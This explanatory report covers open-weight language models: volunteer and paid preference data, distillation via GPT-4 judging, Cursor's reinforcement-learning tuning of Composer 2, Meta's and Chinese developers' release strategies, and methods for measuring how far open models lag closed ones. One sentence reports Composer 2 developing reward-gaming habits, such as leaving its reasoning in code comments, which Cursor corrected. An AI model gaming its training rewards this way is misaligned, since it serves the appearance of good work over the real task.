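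But the test had only 22 questions, so the thousands of votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on other questions. The project found its voters through its own chat server and social media. The model was trained partly on Alpaca's data, which came from an OpenAI model. The model's biggest wins were mostly on questions that ChatGPT refused to answer or hedged on. When asked whether Joe Biden or Joe Rogan would win a street fight, Open Assistant's model picked Biden, calling him taller and more experienced, while ChatGPT declined to speculate.

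Open Assistant's model did worse than ChatGPT on programming. When asked about a function that ran forever on even numbers, Open Assistant's model wrongly blamed the indentation. ChatGPT correctly explained that the function counted down in twos and skipped the number at which it should have stopped.

The result also did not test the full process of training on human feedback, because the reinforcement learning was still under way. Open Assistant's model had learned from the volunteers' written answers, and the project had trained reward models on their rankings.

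### What Meta paid for

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of assistants tuned with human feedback on a much larger scale. The figures for Meta come from *Llama 2* (2023), and the count of Open Assistant pairs comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023).

| Project | Who did the work | Answers written by people | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | About 40 contractors | About 13,000 | At least 198,000 |
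| Open Assistant, 2023 | Over 13,500 volunteers | Up to 69,614 | 17,966 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | Paid annotators | 27,540 | 1,418,091 |

The volunteers wrote more answers than Meta bought, but Meta had set aside millions of examples from other sources because a smaller number of careful ones worked better. Its fine-tuned model also often wrote answers as good as those of the people it had hired. Meta therefore shifted its effort to collecting comparisons between answers, and gathered 79 times as many as Open Assistant. Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* that Meta paid about 8 million dollars for them, or between five and six dollars each.

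Meta also paid annotators to compare answers from recent versions of its model in weekly batches, because a reward model trained on an earlier version's answers becomes unreliable as the assistant improves. Meta did five rounds of reinforcement learning this way. Open Assistant's volunteers mostly ranked answers that other volunteers had written, so their rankings gave less information about the mistakes a particular model was making.

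Meta tested Open Assistant's reward model on comparisons of Llama 2-Chat's answers. It agreed with Meta's annotators about which answer was more helpful 53.8% of the time, little better than guessing. Meta's own reward model scored 63.2%. Part of the difference must come from size, because Open Assistant's model was far smaller. Meta's model also had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. GPT-4, which had no training for this test, scored 58.6%, better than the public reward models.

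### Replacing the judges with GPT-4

Outsiders could avoid the cost of annotators by having GPT-4 judge answers. For each of 63,967 requests, Cui and colleagues collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four answers together, which made its scoring more consistent, and had to give a reason for each score. The resulting dataset, UltraFeedback, contained 340,025 pairs, 19 times as many as Open Assistant's data.

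A reward model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on GPT-4's scores, predicted people's choices correctly 66.8% of the time on average across four public test sets. Adding public comparisons made by people raised this to 71.0%. Meta's 70-billion-parameter reward model led by 1.0, 1.5 and 6.3 points on the three sets where both have results. GPT-4's scores and free public data were therefore enough to reach much of the accuracy Meta had paid for, at least on these tests.

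Hugging Face built the chat model Zephyr from the base model Mistral 7B (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO using UltraFeedback. For each request, they used the answer GPT-4 had rated highest as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 data-centre graphics processors, and nobody on the project had to rate answers by hand. Presser quoted two dollars an hour to rent one such processor, so a four-hour run on all 16 would cost about $130.

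The table compares Zephyr with other models from late 2023 on two tests. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that Alpaca was trained to imitate.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Mistral's own assistant | 7 billion | 6.84 | not given |
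| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| Claude 2 | undisclosed | 8.06 | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.3% |

On MT-Bench, Zephyr beat Meta's Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size that was tuned with over a million human comparisons. But GPT-4 had rated Zephyr's training data and also graded MT-Bench, so the scores partly measure how well Zephyr had learned to give the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly. Zephyr was much worse than the closed models at maths and coding, and it scored 61.4% on the knowledge test MMLU against Llama 2-Chat's 69.8%. Tunstall and colleagues did no work on safety.

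Both stages of Zephyr's tuning were necessary. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on conversations and went straight to DPO, the model learned nothing useful from comparisons between responses.

Ai2 then published complete recipes, with the data and code. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, it tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, first by fine-tuning on written answers, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. The last stage needs no human judges or reward model, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. Ai2 reported that Tülu 3 beat GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the cheaper closed models of the time. A year later it used the same three stages to tune Olmo 3, whose base model it had trained itself.

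### Cursor's Composer 2

Checkable rewards suit programming especially well because a computer can run the code. Cursor sells a program that lets an AI model read and edit a customer's files and run commands. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2. Moonshot then confirmed reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and said that Cursor had access to the weights through an authorised commercial partnership (statement quoted in Willison, 2026).

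Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, Cursor continued the base model's original training, predicting the next token, on a large collection of text that was mostly code. Gudibande and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on a chatbot's answers adds little knowledge, and this phase adds it more directly. To test whether the phase helps, Cursor trained a smaller Qwen model on three different amounts of code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code beforehand, the higher the rewards it earned.

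The second phase was reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model attempted each task several times inside a simulated copy of Cursor's product, and Cursor rewarded code that was correct, short and followed good practice. A penalty for length grew quickly at first and then more slowly, which pushed the model to finish easy tasks fast without rushing hard ones. Cursor adjusted the rewards when the model developed bad habits, such as leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

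Tuning a model the way Cursor does is far beyond a volunteer's budget. Every attempt during training needs its own virtual computer, and Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of them in each cluster and can start more than 500 a second. The training run used graphics processors in three regions of the world.

The table shows what the two phases added. CursorBench uses tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual tests fixing bugs in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests doing jobs by typing commands. The developers reported the figures in brackets. Cursor measured the others, except Claude's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the test's leaderboard.

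| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On CursorBench, Cursor's tuning closed about nine-tenths of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the tuned model scored 73.7, compared with 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's software and 73.0 in Moonshot's own test. Much of the 8.6-point gain in Cursor's software may therefore come from learning to work with Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, the tuned model gained more than ten points over both Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5.

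Composer's general skill at fixing bugs therefore came mostly from Kimi K2.5, while Cursor's training greatly improved it on the longer, vaguer tasks that Cursor's customers bring. The median task in CursorBench requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the usual public tests, and has a much shorter description. Cursor wrote the benchmark, trained the model on similar work and ran the comparison in its own software, all of which favour Composer. But the tasks are private, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

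Composer 2.5 shows the effect of tuning more clearly, because Cursor built it on the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, so any gains over that version didn't come from a newer base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and second for both time and cost per task. Cursor's customers get Composer as a closed model through the company's own program, so in this case an open-weight release helped produce another proprietary product.

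### Feedback from live users

Lambert doubts that tuning by outsiders can keep up. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that reinforcement learning has made access to real users more important. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see people using their coding tools at work and may be able to train directly on the results. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed companies can dominate, though this is a forecast and he gives no measurements.

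AI companies seem to have an advantage in tuning because their customers supply requests to train on. OpenAI took most of the requests for its 2022 training from customers who were trying out early versions of the tuned models, and it had told them it might use their data. All 31,000 requests in the reinforcement-learning step came from customers. Before those models existed, OpenAI had to ask its contractors to invent requests, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely gave it instructions. Outsiders used customers' requests where they could get them. About 20,000 of UltraFeedback's requests came from ShareGPT, where people had posted their conversations with ChatGPT.

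When Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat, its annotators wrote their own requests, and Meta used no data from its users for the written answers. The model trailed GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, but the two models differed in so many other ways that the lack of user data may not be the reason.

Cursor's measurements are relevant to Lambert's related claim that closed models are more useful in practice than open ones with similar test scores. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5 scored 66.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual, close to GPT-5.2's 68.3, but it scored only 42.7 to GPT-5.2's 56.5 on CursorBench, which uses real engineers' tasks. The scores don't show whether training on live use caused that gap. Composer 2 then passed GPT-5.2 on CursorBench after training in simulated sessions, which suggests that a developer can make a lot of progress without live feedback if it knows what its users want done.

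Cursor knows this because it runs a popular product, and it now trains on live use as well. According to Cursor, it gives customers new versions of Composer, uses their interactions as the reward signal and releases improved versions several times a day. A company can therefore have this advantage without training its own base model. Volunteers who tune a downloaded model have no comparable source of data unless the people using it choose to share their conversations.

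## Why did the lead in open models pass from Meta to Chinese companies?

Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of open-weight language models on Hugging Face, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Chinese developers had already moved ahead in quality. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users that April. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed.

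Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights because they had few advanced chips and few foreign customers, and free weights let other companies run the models. American developers have since released large open models of their own, but at the start of December 2026 the best open-weight model was still Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Meta restricted its first LLaMA models to researchers, but the restriction became much less effective once the weights leaked. Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed commercial use. The table lists Meta's main releases since then. Where it gives two sizes, the second is the number of parameters the model uses at a time.

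| Date | Model | Largest size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 70 billion | Same limit, and products must display the Llama name |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | As before, but people may train other models on its answers |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 400 billion (17 billion) | As before, but no rights for companies based in the EU |
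| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Undisclosed | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion) | Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

The limit of 700 million users excluded only a handful of Meta's largest competitors. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences also barred developers from using Llama's output to improve other companies' language models. Llama 3.1 dropped this rule, so developers could distil the 405-billion-parameter model into a smaller one as long as the new model's name began with "Llama".

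Training that model took more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, whereas the largest of the first LLaMA models had needed 2,048 older ones. In Meta's own tests, the newer model scored close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed models of the time.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter on the day of the release. He wrote that Meta earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so giving Llama away would not undercut its revenue. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again. He expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper and more efficient, as they had done with the server designs Meta published. He also thought competitors would soon match any one model, so Meta would lose little by publishing it.

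Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. But he had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities made it irresponsible to do so.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model with about two trillion parameters, but never released it. Neither Scout nor Maverick wrote out long reasoning before answering, although R1 had made that ability available to everyone eleven weeks earlier. Many users found the models weaker than Meta's figures suggested, and Meta had entered a version of Maverick different from the one it released in a public ranking.

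Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid about 14 billion dollars for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released the division's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not publish its weights.

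Meta changed course again that August. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on the 5th, then on the 10th promised an open-weight version and published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, observed that a change made within five days looks like a reaction rather than a planned strategy. He added that companies find it hard to plan around a supplier whose licensing policy changes twice in six months.

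The larger model followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the open-weight version of Muse Spark, with additional safety training. The model can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

Meta did not open Muse Wonder, a stronger system it launched shortly before Muse Spark Open. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

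### The models that overtook Llama

Meta's first strong competitor in open models was the French company Mistral. It released Mistral 7B under the Apache licence in September 2023, and in Mistral's own tests the model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark. Mixtral followed in December. It has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, because a small part of the network chooses which of several specialised blocks to run. It matched or beat the largest Llama 2 on most tests. In February 2024, however, Mistral sold its new flagship, Mistral Large, only as a closed model.

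Many Chinese developers began by building on Llama or copying its design, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. For example, the start-up 01.AI used Llama's network design for Yi, which it released in November 2023, but trained the weights itself.

Alibaba's Qwen models stood out for their range. Qwen3, released three weeks after Llama 4, came in eight sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, all under the Apache licence. The smallest could run on a phone, and teams could fine-tune the largest one their hardware could handle.

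DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model, but R1's users could read every step, and DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper. R1's licence let anyone train other models on its answers. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in American history. Investors feared that good models would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Much of the alarm came from a figure of less than 6 million dollars for training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. That figure covered only the final training run, not research, earlier experiments or the purchase of chips.

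Meinhardt and colleagues argue that V3 and R1 attracted users because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though not the best at everything.

**GLM.** Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 under the MIT licence. The model combined reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which other developers often split between separate models. That December, its successor, GLM-4.6, tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for first place among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena.

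Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them at a time. Moonshot trained it mainly to carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, which was becoming the most valuable use of language models. K2 Thinking added reasoning between the steps.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came third on Artificial Analysis' general index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Interconnects that month, Lambert ranked AI developers by their best model and put Moonshot third and Zhipu fifth, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November.

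Downloads confirm the shift, although they measure it imperfectly because nobody can count how often people use a model after downloading it. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of newly published fine-tuned models were built on a Chinese model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined downloads with other evidence, including how much traffic each model gets through the companies that host it. It also found that Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025 and that the lead then grew.

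### Why companies give their weights away

Serving a popular model takes many computers, and Chinese companies are short of them. American export controls have restricted their access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Once a model's weights are public, cloud companies elsewhere can serve it on their own machines. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that this lets a developer use computing capacity that others have paid for.

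Chan does not think the chip shortage fully explains the strategy. Alibaba's example supports his view, because the company owns a large cloud business and still published dozens of models.

Chinese developers also wanted to reach foreign customers. Lambert argues that they first opened their models because they needed attention, users and feedback, above all from Silicon Valley. A company there might refuse to send its code to a server in China but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. In Lambert's view, most of these developers would otherwise behave like OpenAI or Anthropic and simply try to build the best model.

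Open releases also help with recruitment because researchers want their peers to see their work. Meinhardt and colleagues report that staff at Chinese AI companies regard publication as a way to gain credibility in the field.

Alibaba had been publishing models for almost three years when Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Lambert knew of no earlier public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. Meinhardt and colleagues nevertheless judge that state support played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open models.

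Some companies publish weights partly because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, so a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge. Lambert expects this to leave them less money for training the next generation, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has made a similar argument against open models. Meta has much less to lose because, as Patience points out, it was never likely to earn much from selling access to a model of Muse Glimmer's size. Meta also does not have to pay for requests that customers run on their own hardware.

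Nvidia gains in another way, because anyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models with the open-source software of the 1980s, whose successors now support most of the internet.

### Why companies stop

A developer that publishes its weights pays for the training, but any hosting company can then sell access to the model without having paid for that training. Moonshot tries to recover some of this money through K3's licence, which requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement first.

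The developer also learns less about its users. Meta gives API customers a steep discount if they let it train on their requests and the answers. Patience notes that a downloaded copy of Muse Glimmer sends back nothing, neither requests nor records of failure. Competitors can also use a free model to train or grade their own. Some companies also cite safety, as Wang did, but that argument is hard to separate from the commercial ones because a closed model is also easier to sell.

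Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, released its Ernie 4.5 models as open models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of the country's most prominent defenders of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such changes partly to competition, since customers who can use Qwen or DeepSeek for free have little reason to pay for a model that is no better.

Alibaba had long given away smaller models but sold its largest ones only through its own cloud. In July 2026, days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of the very large Qwen 3.8, and Lambert took this as a sign that Chinese companies were becoming still more open. But in mid-November, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and had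 not released the weights.

The difference probably comes from what each company still had to gain. Baidu had lost ground to DeepSeek and Alibaba and needed developers to try its models. Alibaba already had the world's most downloaded model family, and a strong model that runs only on Alibaba's cloud brings in paying customers.

### The American response

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Shortly after R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later and did not publish its weights.

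In December 2025 the larger gpt-oss was the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, but 22 models from five Chinese developers and one from Mistral ranked above it. The Arena ranking overstates how far behind it was. Meinhardt and colleagues also list scores on Artificial Analysis' index of ten tests for 22 of these 23 models, and gpt-oss, with 59 points, scored higher than 19 of them and lower than three. It was good at tasks with right answers, but Arena voters liked its style less.

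More American releases came in the summer of 2026. Thinking Machines, a start-up, published its first model, Inkling, in July. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, "Meta are back in the open weights game!" Mozilla wrote in September that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the six weeks since its first edition. It did not name the lab, but Mozilla (2026) announced that edition on 14 July, so the lab must be Meta.

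Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day that put more weight on competition with China than his 2024 letter, which had mostly explained why openness was good for Meta and for developers. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that American open models should be the best in the world and that restricting foreign ones would not achieve this. He asked Washington instead to loosen the rules on training data, which he said put American developers at a disadvantage. He also defended distillation, the method Meta had just used for Glimmer. Meta's independent directors would gain the power to approve safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

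Amazon published its first open-weight language model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, uses 55 billion of them at a time and handles only text. Amazon (2026) said customers had asked for models they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Cost was also a concern. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months.

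Amazon can profit from Ergo even though the weights are free, because it rents out the computers to run it on. It sells access to Ergo on its own cloud, and the model's fastest version runs on chips that Amazon designed, according to Millward (2026), *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

Amazon's announcement compares Ergo with other recent models. The tests include a coding benchmark (DeepSWE), office tasks (AutomationBench) and scientific computing tasks (Terminal-Bench Science). Artificial Analysis ran the office tasks, and Amazon ran nearly all the other tests.

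| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu, China | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 |

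Amazon's Ergo is far ahead of Muse Spark Open, which Meta had called the most capable American open-weight model seven weeks earlier. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any open-weight model on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison. Ergo leads on the ninth and on three private tests that Amazon wrote. Amazon kept the data for those tests out of Ergo's training, but the tests come from Amazon's own businesses, so they may still favor Ergo.

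## How is the lag measured, and how long is it?

Most estimates of the lag count the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The major open-weight models released since mid-2024 were two to six months behind on release day. The average over every day of early 2026 is longer, at four to six months, partly because the lag keeps growing until the next open release.

Some published figures fall far outside this range. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, was 16 months behind in one study, 71 days behind in another and level with the best closed model in a third. The studies compared it with different closed models and treated near ties differently. The newsletter SemiAnalysis claims that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era of AI. That claim depends on three eras and a handful of tests that its writers picked, and other indexes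 don't support it.

### Looking back from an open model's score

Raschka applied the look-back method to releases between May 2024 and December 2026. He used the Progress Index, a general measure of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was the first closed model to score at least that much, so the lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open-weight model since.

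Raschka counts the lag from the day anyone could download the weights. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since October, so counting from then would give a shorter lag. The table lists his lags for the major releases. The last column comes from counting back the number of days in each lag.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed models first reached that level in |
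|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | September 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | June 2026 |

These lags don't shrink steadily. They are also sensitive to small differences in score, because the closed frontier rises only when a company releases a better model. Ergo scored 323, only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but its lag on 3 December was 84 days longer. Ergo's lag is counted from Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro's from the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5 must therefore have scored at least 323 but less than 337. If Ergo had scored one point more than Fable 5, its lag at release would have been 91 days instead of 175.

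### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

Raschka's figures are backward-looking. They start from an open-weight model and measure how long ago closed models reached the same ability. A forward-looking lag starts from a closed model and measures how long it takes an open-weight model to match it.

The two lags can differ for the same release. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which was 148 days old by then. If no other open-weight model reached Fable 5's level sooner, people who wanted a downloadable model that capable waited 148 days. K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag was only 64 days, because it surpassed Fable 5 and reached a level that closed models had attained more recently.

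The forward-looking lag is more useful to governments preparing for a new ability, but nobody can measure it for the newest closed models until open-weight models match them. On 3 December, no open-weight model had matched Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Progress Index with 368 points. An average that left out such unfinished waits would be too low, because longer waits are more likely to be unfinished. This is one reason to prefer backward-looking figures for comparing years, but they describe the closed models of some months ago and are little help in predicting how long today's leader will stay ahead.

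### How Epoch AI combines many tests

Single benchmarks don't last long enough to measure the lag over several years. The best models eventually solve nearly every problem in a test, and their scores no longer show which is better. A test hard enough to separate today's models would have given the models of 2023 scores near zero. Also, no model has taken every test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's ability and on two properties of the test:

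expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (its ECI score), D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

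| Model's ECI score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Reading the table in reverse shows how the index turns scores on different tests into one number. A model that gets 59% on WeirdML and another that gets 72% on ARC-AGI both have an ability of about 150. The tests' difficulties and slopes aren't known in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' abilities by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models that took several tests link the scales of those tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better.

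ECI scores use an arbitrary scale on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its test results lie between 10% and 90%, because a result near 0% or 100% gives little information about the model's ability. This rule can delay scores for new models. In October 2025, Epoch AI could not yet score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or the Chinese model MiniMax-M2, so the lag probably looked longer than it was.

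Small errors in the index become large errors in the lag. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April 2026, at 151.6, with a 90% range of 148.4 to 159.3. The best closed score rose from 154.2 in December 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, the range covers about nine months of progress. Comparisons between two models are less uncertain than this range suggests, because some errors, such as a wrong estimate of a test's difficulty, raise or lower the scores of similar models together.

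According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index behind Raschka's figures also uses item response theory and keeps one scale over time. Raschka chose it because the company's better-known Intelligence Index averages tests that change from version to version.

### Epoch AI's three estimates

Epoch AI's first estimate of the lag was much longer than its later ones. TIME reported in November 2024 that an Epoch AI study had put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. The study compared hundreds of models released since 2018 on individual benchmarks and training compute. The lag varied widely by benchmark, from 5 to 22 months according to a later Epoch AI passage that the Longterm Wiki reproduces.

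In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best closed and open scores over time as two lines, then measured the horizontal distance between them at each level of the index. The average score gap was 7 points, with a range of 0 to 14.

Much of the fall in the estimated lag, from a year to three and a half months, must come from the change of method, because open models cannot have sped up enough to explain it. The later estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes nearly two years before the first study appeared. The 2025 estimate uses a combined index and counts an open model as having caught up when the difference between its score and the proprietary model's is too small to be statistically significant.

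Epoch AI changed the method again for its May 2026 estimate, which covers 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11.

The rule for ties has a large effect on this result. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated its index from random samples of its benchmark results, in which some results could appear more than once and others not at all. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

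The increase from three and a half months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is well inside the range for the earlier estimate, and one average gives equal weight to each level of the index while the other gives equal weight to each day. Epoch AI says its 2026 figure may still be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their strongest models.

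Any average that reaches back to 2023 is also a poor guide to 2026, because it includes GPT-4's unusually long lead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months.

Epoch AI has also measured a different lag, between Chinese and American models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. That comparison excludes Llama and other American open models and includes closed Chinese ones. The lag on a single skill can also differ from the lag on a general index. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, similar to the six to seven months it found for hacking skills.

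### How one model can be 16 months, 71 days and no time behind

The lag measured for Llama 3.1 405B depends heavily on the closed model chosen for comparison. Epoch AI's 2024 report gives a lag of 16 months, from the release of the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. This is a forward-looking lag, the time open developers needed to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* measures the same kind of lag using only WeirdML and also finds that it is more than a year.

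Raschka counts 71 days back from the release of Llama 3.1 405B to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B had passed GPT-4, so the closed models closest to it in performance were newer than GPT-4.

Raschka's chart begins in that same month, which raises the question of whether an earlier closed model had already reached Llama's score. Epoch AI's October 2025 scores suggest not:

| Model | Released | ECI score in October 2025 |
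|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.8 |
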